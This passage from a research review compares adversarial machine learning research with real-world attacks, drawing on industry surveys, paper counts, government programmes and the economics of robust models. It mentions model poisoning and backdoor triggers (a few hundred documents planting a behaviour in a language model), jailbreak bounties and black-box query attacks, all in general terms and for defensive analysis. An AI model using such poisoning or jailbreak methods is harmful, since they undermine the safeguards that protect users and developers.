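Successful evasion tends to leave no record. Boulila and colleagues saw only messages that an employee had found suspicious, while about 50 million others reached inboxes each month. If one in 100,000 of those was malicious, that would be another 500 malicious messages a month, as many as the experts confirmed. The unreported attacks would also include the most convincing ones, and researchers can't tell from the reported messages whether those attacks used better methods.

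Investigators who have the malicious page still usually don't know how the attacker arrived at it. The 4-degree colour shift could be a guess, the result of testing many values against a filter, or a setting copied from a forum. A page optimised by an algorithm might look like one adjusted by hand. The lack of evidence that attackers use gradients therefore partly reflects how hard such evidence would be to recognise.

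The companies with the best data mostly keep it private. The firm that supplied the 9,000 uncertain pages is anonymous. Boulila and colleagues published their software but can't share the e-mails, which contain personal information. Vendors publish cases, but they choose which ones to present and profit when readers are worried. A company that has been attacked has an incentive to reassure readers, and Microsoft and Amazon themselves made the statements that their customers came to no harm.

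These gaps make it easy to underestimate attackers, and so do the simple methods on record. Phishers don't have to try anything harder as long as a cropped logo or a free hosting service gets a page past the filter, so we can't tell from the records whether they could carry out a gradient attack if the simple tricks stopped working. Their responses to other obstacles suggest that some would try. When filters began treating new domains as suspicious, phishers registered theirs earlier, and when scanners began to open links, phishers put tests for human visitors in front of their pages.

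## Surveys of organisations that use machine learning

Anonymous questionnaires can reveal some attacks that never reach the incident records, as well as what people know about attacks, what worries them most and which defences they have. Researchers have run several such surveys since about 2020. None used a random sample of companies, so the percentages describe the people who answered and are only a rough guide to everyone else.

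### Twenty-eight organisations

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about how they protect their models (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Twenty-two worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking, where one would expect people to take security more seriously than average.

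Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it counts three government organisations that didn't properly answer the question.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Security engineers mostly had no way to detect or respond to such attacks. One analyst was mainly concerned about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and found attacks on models "futuristic" in comparison.

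When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would harm them most, ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries and recording the answers. Only two chose adversarial examples, the subject of most of the laboratory work on images. Siva Kumar and colleagues think poisoning may have ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from abuse users sent it and started posting abusive tweets within a day of its launch. Each organisation could choose only one attack, but the published counts add up to 29, so at least one count is wrong.

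### What 139 practitioners had seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected 139 anonymous questionnaires. They recruited unpaid participants from their own networks and by direct message in online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Of the participants, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. The true level of awareness is probably lower, because nine people declined after looking at the questionnaire, saying they knew too little or the topic wasn't relevant to them.

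Grosse and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI-based systems and, if so, what happened. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. Six of them described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine gave no usable details. Only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning.

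Two of those five cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. This leaves three, or about 2%. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. Another was a vague report of systems retrained to give false outputs. In the third, workers labelling training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

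The five don't include everything the participants had seen. Asked later about a different kind of attack, one participant wrote that users were testing comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then sharing the results. This is evasion by trial and error, much like Graham-Cumming's experiment on his own filter. About a quarter of the participants were academics with no industry experience, which Grosse and colleagues think may have made attacks look rarer than they are.

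### What they feared more

Grosse and colleagues asked participants about the most pressing security challenges before naming any particular attack. They sorted the replies by subject, and a reply could count under more than one. Problems with data, such as leaks or the handling of medical records, came up 52 times and ordinary security problems 35 times. Attacks on machine learning came up 21 times, with seven mentions of poisoning and three of evasion. About half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next twelve months was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely.

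The participants then rated the relevance of several attacks and explained their ratings. One attack, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training, was fictitious. Some participants were very concerned about it, but the group as a whole rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks. The ratings therefore reflect some judgement rather than just a habit of agreeing that threats are serious.

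People who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data (14 replies), that the attack didn't apply to their use of machine learning (9) or that nobody would be motivated to try it (8). The reasons for dismissing evasion were similar. Some of these arguments are good. For example, a company that trains only on its own clinical studies is at little risk from documents that strangers put on the web. But five people dismissed evasion because of their training data, such as its high quality, even though evasion doesn't involve changing the training data.

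Participants who reported knowledge of attacks on machine learning rated them as more relevant and had more protective measures. It isn't clear which came first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the attacks. The measures also included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so a company could have several of them and still use a model that fails against a simple attack.

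### How much access an attacker has

One way to test the claim that outsiders can't reach the system is to ask people how their systems are set up. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, the model's weights, its inputs and its outputs, and compared the answers with the access that published attacks require.

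The gradient-based evasion attacks behind most robustness scores need the model's weights and a way to submit inputs. Outsiders had both in only 4.1% of cases. In another 34.6%, they could submit inputs but not see the weights, so they would have to use black-box attacks, many of which take hundreds of queries. The table compares the number of queries that eleven published attacks needed with the number that participants' systems allowed.

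| Number of queries | Published attacks that need this many | Systems that allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |
| No answer | | 19.1% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research has concentrated on a range that is rare in practice, since eight of the eleven attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries and only 4.8% of systems have a limit in that range. This makes the mismatch look larger than it is, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. If we add up the rows, an attack that needs 1,000 queries is possible on at least 24.1% of the systems, and one that needs 100 is possible on 28.9%. Reducing the number of queries tenfold would therefore make the attack possible on only another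 4.8% of systems. Reducing it to a handful could add up to 15.5% more, so their advice to study attacks that need fewer than 100 queries still makes sense. Companies that allow unlimited queries could also easily set a limit.

In most of the poisoning papers the researchers considered, the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of participants took that share of their data from public sources, and 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. But about four in ten of those who said this trained partly on public data, which an outsider could alter before the company collected it, as Carlini and colleagues showed with expired web domains. An attacker may also need less than the assumed share, since 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in a language model.

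These figures probably understate how exposed the systems were, because the survey counted clients as insiders along with employees, and a client can be an adversary. Respondents' knowledge of security had no measurable relation to how much access their systems gave. Models seem to be closed to outsiders for other reasons, perhaps because the company only uses them internally, and that protection would disappear if the company decided to sell access. The results also don't apply to most language-model agents, because Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, and because anyone can send text to an agent that reads e-mail.

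### Whose job it is

Two interview studies looked more closely at how people think about attacks. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. They also approached two multinational companies, but both declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Each participant drew a diagram of a machine-learning project and marked where an attack could happen.

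Four of the 15 participants said that attacks on the model were the responsibility of someone else, such as another team or the client. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, though nobody seemed to doubt that criminals steal passwords. One who worked on medical software said, "I'm not sure what the benefit is." A participant from a cybersecurity company had seen plenty of deliberate attacks by "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud" who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. This fits the incident records, in which phishers mostly rely on simple tricks.

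Bieringer and colleagues also found defences that the participants didn't think of as defences. Some companies had a person check the training data, and others regularly retrained their models. Both can make an attack harder, but the companies mostly did them to improve the product. Surveys about defences against adversarial attacks could easily miss such measures and make companies look less protected than they are.

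Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, hiring them through the freelancing website Upwork and paying each $89 for 90 minutes. The job offer didn't mention security, so that it wouldn't attract only people already interested in it. Nearly half of the interviewees had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had implemented a defence against it, only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before release, and none monitored their models for attacks.

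Hardly any participants could say who was responsible for protecting the model. Their suggestions included the security programmers, the IT department, the web developers and the owner of the company. One said that in the companies where he had worked, "nobody cares about this". Another said that the security team and his own lived in "two different sets of worlds". Freelancers may know less than permanent staff about who does what in a company, and Mink and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative. But Microsoft's interviews at 28 organisations found that security staff, on whom the data scientists were relying, were themselves relying on software suppliers. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already safe against attacks, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to handle the problem.

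Some of this confidence came from a misunderstanding. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study worked for a company that let outsiders query its models over the internet. He knew about adversarial examples but wrongly thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. A black-box attack needs only the query access the company already gave outsiders.

### What counts as an AI-related breach

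Most of these answers are several years old, and more recent publications don't necessarily update them. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals about attacks on models for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, and recruited some of them through posters at a 2023 conference. They report that people with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks, while people with a background in machine learning weren't. With 12 people, one or two different answers could change that result.

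In a much larger survey from 2026, the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, questioned 536 people in IT and security. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, 78% of organisations reported AI-enabled attacks (45% confirmed and 33% suspected). In such an attack, the attacker uses AI, for example to write the scripts for an ordinary break-in, and the target may not have a machine-learning model at all. The 78% therefore doesn't measure how often attackers target models. As reported, the rest of the survey is about how well AI tools help security staff with their own work, such as sorting alerts.

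VentureBeat reports that 77% of companies surveyed by HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, had identified "AI-related breaches" and that all the rest were uncertain whether anyone had attacked their models. By contrast, 3.6% of respondents in the survey of 139 practitioners described an attack on machine learning.

Much of that gap could come from the wording. VentureBeat doesn't give HiddenLayer's exact question, but "AI-related breach" could cover an employee pasting confidential text into a chatbot, or a stolen password to a server that happens to store a model. Grosse and colleagues also asked a broad question, and their result would have been 17.3% if they hadn't asked people to describe what happened. The figure drops similarly in a survey by the research company Gartner, which VentureBeat also cites. In that survey, 41% of organisations reported some kind of AI security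 incident, but only 27% of the incidents were malicious attacks on the organisation's AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation had one incident, about 11% of all the organisations surveyed had such an attack, and some of those attacks may have been ordinary break-ins.

It also matters whether a survey counts people or companies. VentureBeat says that 73% of enterprises in a Gartner survey had hundreds or thousands of AI models. Suppose a company has 150 models, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of being involved in some AI-related breach. The chance of at least one breach in the year is

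1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.78

So 78% of such companies could truthfully report a breach, although 99% of their models had no problem. A data scientist who works on one or two of those models would most likely have nothing to report.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Surveys are fairly good evidence about awareness and priorities, because people know what they have heard of and what they worry about. They are also reasonable evidence about defences if the questions are specific and go to someone who would know the answers. But people can report only the attacks they noticed, and most respondents in these studies had no way to detect one.

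The 3.6% is therefore compatible with very different rates of attack. The true share would be about 7% if victims had an even chance of noticing an attack, and 72% if they had a one-in-twenty chance. To narrow this range, Grosse and colleagues asked people in their survey of 271 practitioners to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers varied widely around an average of 50, and Grosse and colleagues discarded the question as uninformative.

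## Counts of papers, programmes and money

Papers and grants are publicly recorded, so they can be counted, but the totals depend heavily on what one includes. Published counts of papers on robustness range from a few hundred to more than 30,000.

### The number of papers

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) put the number of adversarial ML papers from the previous six years at more than 2,300, or about 32 a month.

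Nicholas Carlini, who helped break the image defences of 2018, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples posted to the public archive arXiv. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. A group at the university now updates it automatically and found another 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, bringing the total to about 16,500.

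The recent papers appeared at about 240 a month. If Anderson's count covers roughly the same kind of paper as Carlini's list, the average between early 2021 and September 2025 was about 200 a month. Output therefore still seems to be growing, though the switch to an automatic count could also explain the difference.

The program that continues the list scores each paper from 0% to 100% by weighting its words, much as early spam filters did. In testing, it ranked a paper that belonged on the list above one that didn't 99.8% of the time. Waseda University includes every paper that scores at least 40%, so some that don't belong are included. The papers for August 2026, for example, include one on detecting database attacks with a web firewall and another on recognising machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

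The program could also be missing newer work. It learned from papers that Carlini listed before September 2025, so it is best at recognising their vocabulary. Several papers on prompt injection from August 2026 scored only 58% to 67%, while most papers that scored above 90% covered more traditional subjects, such as attacks on image classifiers. Other papers on language-model agents may well have fallen below the cutoff.

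### Robustness as a share of AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts English-language articles in a much larger collection. For 2019 to 2024, its page on adversarial machine learning lists 8,984 articles with authors in China (27% of the total) and 6,064 with authors in the United States (18%), which implies a total of about 33,000.

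ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same period, which it puts at roughly 10% of all AI research. That implies a total of about 2 million AI articles, of which about 1.7% are on adversarial machine learning. Adversarial machine learning has more articles than the 23,000 ETO counts on autonomy, a topic that includes self-driving vehicles, and about a quarter as many as the 130,000 it counts on large language models.

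ETO's six-year total of 33,000 papers is twice the number on Carlini's list, which covers a period twice as long. ETO draws on far more sources, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of the rest could come from papers on generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two networks against each other. Despite their name, these involve no attacker, so ETO's total would be too high if its category includes them.

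ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on ensuring that AI systems work as intended in real-world conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. The category includes work on adversarial examples, bias, explainability and much else, but ETO's *AI safety* page shows that it can't include most adversarial machine learning research in every country.

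| Country | Adversarial machine learning, 2019–2024 | Growth | AI safety, 2019–2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 6,772 | 365% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 11,829 | 66% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 2,327 | 1,481% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 2,471 | 119% |
| Germany | 905 | −13% | 2,588 | 139% |

China has 2,212 more articles on adversarial machine learning than on AI safety, so at least that many adversarial machine learning articles must fall outside ETO's safety category. One reason may be that ETO is less likely to count an article as safety research if it focuses mainly on benchmark gains, as many robustness papers do. ETO also sorts articles with a model trained on the output of imperfect rules, each required to be right at least 74% of the time. Adding the two categories together, or treating one as part of the other, is therefore a mistake.

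The fall in American output doesn't seem to reflect a general loss of interest in security. According to ETO's *AI + cybersecurity*, American articles on that subject rose by 118% over the same six years. Researchers may have moved to language models and published under other labels. The figures also stop in 2024, too early to include most of the work on agents.

A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except the one 2026 conference that hadn't yet taken place. The model classified 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers. Of those, 298 were on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and 199 on safeguards. Together, these three topics make up 1.4% of all the papers.

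This count must omit most classic robustness work. It includes only nine safety papers of any kind from 2019, whereas Athalye and colleagues found nine papers proposing one type of image defence at a single conference in 2018. The sorting model labelled a paper as AI safety only if it concerned advanced AI systems or models that pursue the wrong goals, which would exclude most papers on fooling image classifiers.

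The count includes only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 robustness papers date from 2023 or later. Safety papers of all kinds rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, and had already reached 999 in 2026. Papers on agents probably account for much of this growth, but that is unproven because the published totals don't count them separately.

### What the papers study

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers that the four leading computer-security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 (5.7%) on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks. Seventy-eight of those papers covered only deep learning. Many real systems, such as Facebook's spam filter, combine deep learning with simpler methods, and the other ten papers provide little evidence of how well such systems withstand attacks.

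Only three papers gave the cost of an attack in dollars, and they counted only expenses, not the attacker's time and skill. Papers on attacks usually reported the number of queries, and papers on defences reported how much the defence reduced performance. A company can't easily use either measure to decide what to protect first. Spending $60 on expired web domains to control part of a training set is an obvious threat, but an attack that needs 500 queries could be cheap or expensive, depending on who has to design it and whether the company blocks suspicious accounts.

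The review covers only the most selective security conferences and ends before the recent work on language models. But security researchers have more reason than most to think about what attackers can afford, so papers at machine-learning conferences from those years probably didn't deal with cost much better. Apruzzese and colleagues also found that only half of the papers came with source code, which makes it harder for companies to try published defences and for other researchers to check them.

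*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct estimate of how few papers study real systems. It puts the share with realistic settings at roughly 1%, or 60 out of 6,000. The figure comes from a talk by Florian Tramèr, and the paper doesn't explain how he counted or what qualified as realistic. Both numbers are round, so this looks more like an expert's rough estimate than the result of a systematic review.

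Tramèr is a good person to ask, since he has worked on several such attacks. Al-Maliki and colleagues list four examples of attacks on real systems, and he co-wrote the papers on three of them. One is the study of poisoned web data that included the $60 domains, and another evaded programs that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The example he did not work on used altered music to get past copyright detectors, including YouTube's. However, Al-Maliki and colleagues want researchers to turn from robustness to socially beneficial uses of adversarial attacks, and a low figure helps their case.

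Researchers also disagree about which attacks are realistic. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini judged well-known attacks by whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and had a sensible threat model. The attack on ad blockers appears to have met all three criteria. Al-Maliki and colleagues call its threat model uncommon, because the attacker has full knowledge of a model that runs on the user's own computer. The attack on Chrome's phishing filter also assumes this. By a strict standard, neither study would be realistic, even though both involve software that ordinary people use.

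The 1% estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. If it still held today, about 165 of the 16,500 papers would have realistic settings. If the true share were 5%, about 825 would, and work on real systems would still be a small part of the field. The estimate also predates most of the work on language-model agents, where researchers can often test a commercial model by paying for access, so the share may have risen since 2023.

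### Government programmes

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence, published its final report in March 2021. The commission found that, with rare exceptions, protecting AI systems had been an afterthought, and that investment in research and development was inadequate.

Two relevant government programmes were already running. One was GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had announced in 2019. It aimed to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defences that work against many kinds of attack at once, and test those defences properly. In December 2021, its research teams released public tools, including a platform called Armory for running attacks against defences and a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches. These are useful to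 researchers, but the CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows that nobody has managed to guarantee robustness against deception.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019 to study a form of poisoning that leaves a model working normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, prepared collections of clean and poisoned models and ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen. This is a better test than most defences get, because the teams neither chose the attacks nor ran the evaluation. But the organisers planted the triggers, so the results show only how well a detector finds known kinds of poisoning.

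DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025. It is the largest change since the commission's report, at least in what the programmes study. SABER aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions to assess how robust they are in use. This is very close to the work that critics of the field say is missing. DARPA needed a new programme for it six years after announcing GARD, which suggests that the Pentagon still had too little of it. The results may never become public, since they would show how to defeat a weapon and could easily be classified for that reason.

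In October 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute opened a grant scheme for research on wider risks from AI, with £8.5 million planned in total and £4 million in the first round. In March 2025, it announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, with up to £200,000 per project, for subjects that include the safeguards around language models. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025, with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. The three schemes total £28.5 million. None of them is only for robustness, so the amount they spend on it is at most that total and probably much less.

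Private donors also fund some of this research. In the count of conference papers, 120 AI safety papers acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, while ten acknowledged the next most frequent philanthropic funder. These figures cover every kind of safety research and count papers instead of dollars, but they suggest that the field's philanthropic support depends heavily on one donor's priorities.

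### What AI developers disclose

Large AI developers publish the rewards they offer to outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total to the winners of its jailbreak contest of February 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for exceptional security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, and later that year it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to dangerous biological questions. Google opened a separate bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000. The programme pays for attacks that make a product do something harmful, such as unlock a door, but not for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text.

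These figures are the price of a single discovery, so they are a poor measure of a company's total effort. A company offering a maximum of $100,000 might pay it every week or never. Bounties also exclude the work of the company's own staff and the computing power used to train models to resist attacks, which could easily cost far more.

In the count of conference papers, 107 of the safety papers have at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 have at least one from OpenAI and 51 have at least one from Anthropic. These papers cover every safety subject, so fewer are about robustness.

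Companies contribute only a small share of the papers on adversarial machine learning. The ten most prolific account for at most 2.5% of the articles in ETO's count. Their totals add up to 836, but this counts an article twice if its authors come from two of the companies. Microsoft leads with 140. By contrast, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared safety and reliability research on generative AI at leading companies and universities, and found it highly concentrated in a handful of companies. But that study also considered how influential the research was, and company papers are often highly cited. Nvidia's 32 articles in ETO's count have received an average of 239 citations each, compared with 26 for articles with authors in China.

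The number of papers can also be a poor guide to how much research a company does. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* warns that companies such as Google and Microsoft may keep much of their security research private, or publish it on their own websites, where ETO doesn't count it. An engineer who fixes a weakness in a spam filter has good reason not to publish the fix, because spammers could read it. Research on deployed systems is therefore more likely to be missing from these counts than research on public image collections.

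### Which shortage the counts support

The counts show no shortage of papers. Even the cautious total of 16,500 is far more than any company's security team could read, and the field has kept growing.

The counts support the claim that few published studies look at deployed systems, though less firmly than critics sometimes suggest. The 1% estimate is second-hand, and its method is unknown. The review of security conferences is much more careful, but it recorded the kinds of models and costs that papers considered, not how many papers attacked a product. Both sources still suggest that such studies are rare, and DARPA's decision to start SABER is further evidence.

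Counts of papers and grants don't measure how many defences are in use. A company may be well protected by ordinary measures such as regular retraining without publishing a paper or applying for a grant.

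## Explanations for the low effort on deployed systems

Researchers publish few studies of deployed systems, and companies seem to use few of the defences that researchers propose, but the two shortages may well have different causes. Lack of access can prevent researchers from publishing a study of a bank's fraud detector, but it doesn't explain why the bank would leave its own detector unprotected.

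### The case for leaving models unprotected

Companies may simply be right that robust models aren't worth the money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued in 2025 that this is true of most of them. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z, when a share p of all inputs are attacks. In their formula, every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while attacks on the robust model succeed only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, the average cost per input, counted in mistakes, is

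ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

The costs are equal when

z = A · p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth deploying only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points.

Real robust models make more mistakes under attack than the formula assumes. Based on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best robust model makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary network only if at least 1.5% of the images are attacks.

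But an attack can cost far more than a mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a bank should have refused. An honest borrower may still repay it, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as a mistake, the company can give up 8.7 points of accuracy under their formula, instead of 0.95. Their advice therefore depends heavily on attacks being rare.

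They also cite the cost of training, which they say can easily be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for a robust model. A model that normally costs $100,000 to train would then cost at least $10 million. Bartoldson's team estimated that the cost would be nine times higher, or about $900,000 for the same model. Either sum would deter a company that retrains every few months.

The evidence that attacks are rare is mixed. Raff and colleagues judge the rate of poisoning, and of any attack with full knowledge of the model, to be roughly zero, but they did not measure these rates. They cite a study Raff co-wrote, in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge. But Cylance and Google both put their detectors on customers' computers, where an attacker can study them. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning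 was one of the few viable remedies for Cylance.

In most other cases they recommend cheaper protection. A company can require a credit card to open an account, add hand-written rules, or retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. It can also digitally sign each labelled training example to make later tampering detectable, but that doesn't help if the example was already poisoned when it arrived.

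They also suggest that experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If the experts check 3,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of its inputs. This works only if the experts can recognise an attack, and Evtimov and colleagues note that it is hard to distinguish an attack from an input that is merely new.

### Cost-based threat modelling

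Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs for both attacker and defender. The designer first estimates roughly how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. Likelihood and damage together give the risk, and a defence is worth building if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Of the 88 security papers they reviewed, 27% didn't mention cost.

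Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who explained in 2022 why adversarial examples weren't the company's main concern. Many more common attacks already got past detectors, he wrote, so "why prioritize this one?" He added that criminals can easily compute an adversarial example but would find it much harder to build a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. Attackers could soon need far less effort if somebody built such a tool and sold it, as criminals already do with phishing kits.

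Companies that ignored earlier warnings don't seem to have lost much. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The share in public incident records is nowhere near that high.

Whether a robust model is worth deploying can depend on how much each attack costs. Suppose a payment company's fraud filter makes 10 million decisions a month, and a robust version would be one percentage point less accurate, adding 100,000 errors. If each error costs $0.10, perhaps for an automatic message asking the customer to confirm a payment, the added errors cost $10,000 a month. The robust version would also prevent 300 of the 500 attacks the filter faces each month. That would save only $3,000 if each attack costs the company $10, too little to justify switching, but $30,000 if each costs $100,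 which is enough.

The number of attacks may not stay at 500, however. Suppose each attack costs the company $10, earns the criminal $10 and costs the criminal $5 to carry out. Every attack on the ordinary filter then makes a $5 profit, so more criminals join in and the number of attacks doubles each month. After two months there are 2,000 attacks, and preventing 60% of them would save the company $12,000, enough to justify the robust filter.

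Criminals would also respond to the new filter. If it stops 60% of attacks, an attempt earns $4 on average and costs $5, so they might give up. Or they might find a method that the filter stops only 20% of the time.

| Attacks a month | Cost of each | Share prevented | Saving | Net result after the $10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $10 | 60% | $3,000 | −$7,000 |
| 500 | $100 | 60% | $30,000 | +$20,000 |
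| 2,000 | $10 | 60% | $12,000 | +$2,000 |
| 2,000 | $10 | 100%, because criminals give up | $20,000 | +$10,000 |
| 2,000 | $10 | 20%, because criminals adapt | $4,000 | −$6,000 |

A company that counts only its current attacks can therefore overestimate or underestimate its need for robustness. Raff and colleagues accept that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They already advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to make robustness a priority.

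Researchers who defend the low effort often point out that real attackers don't seem to use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* adds that outsiders can't normally query software that monitors a network for break-ins, and that the features it measures depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on such software. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker could instead try random changes to a file and keep whichever works best. A defence against evasion may therefore be useful even if attackers never use gradients.

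Data support part of the case for neglecting robustness. Making a model robust reduces its accuracy and takes more computing power, and most recorded attacks are simple. The frequency of attacks and their cost to a particular company are mostly private or unknown. Neglect could be the right choice for most companies, but the surveys suggest that few have weighed the risk against these drawbacks, since many of the people who build models had never heard of the attacks.

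### Distrust of defences

A buyer who knows the research has good reason to be sceptical, because adaptive attacks have defeated most of the published defences that researchers tested for images and language models. A defence that fails can be worse than none, since the company pays for it and may then take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

Many defences also don't fit the way companies run their systems. In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) point out that adversarial training means retraining whenever somebody discovers a new kind of attack, and that updating every deployed copy of a model is hard. They conclude from a literature review that few defences suit deployed systems, other than those that clean up the input.

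The failures of earlier defences are well documented, but their effect on buyers is conjecture. None of the surveys asked companies whether they had considered a defence and rejected it because earlier ones had failed. Distrust of defences can't explain the behaviour of people who don't know they exist. It is a more plausible explanation for large technology companies, whose own researchers have broken many of the defences.

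### What researchers can measure

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped start the work on small perturbations. The group found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly.

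They then looked for real situations that fit different limits on what an attacker can do. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or refilm the picture, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. They found no compelling case in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Designing a subtle pattern that fools a car takes expertise and may not work on the real product, whereas anybody can knock the sign over. A car must cope with a missing sign anyway, because signs also blow down in the wind. The usual limit on how much an attack may change an image is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually exceeds that limit.

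Researchers kept using the small tests despite this criticism, probably in part because the tests give every paper a number that others can compare. Systems in use are much harder to score. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the move to language models has made research problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong, but a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is "harmful", a term with no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

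Finding the strongest attack is also harder for language models than for images. Automatic search finds better attacks on images than people do, but when Rando and colleagues wrote, human experts still outperformed automatic methods on language models. Poisoning experiments can require a separate training run for every comparison, and one run of a large model can cost millions of dollars. Developers also change their commercial models without announcing it, so a second team repeating an experiment may be testing a different system.

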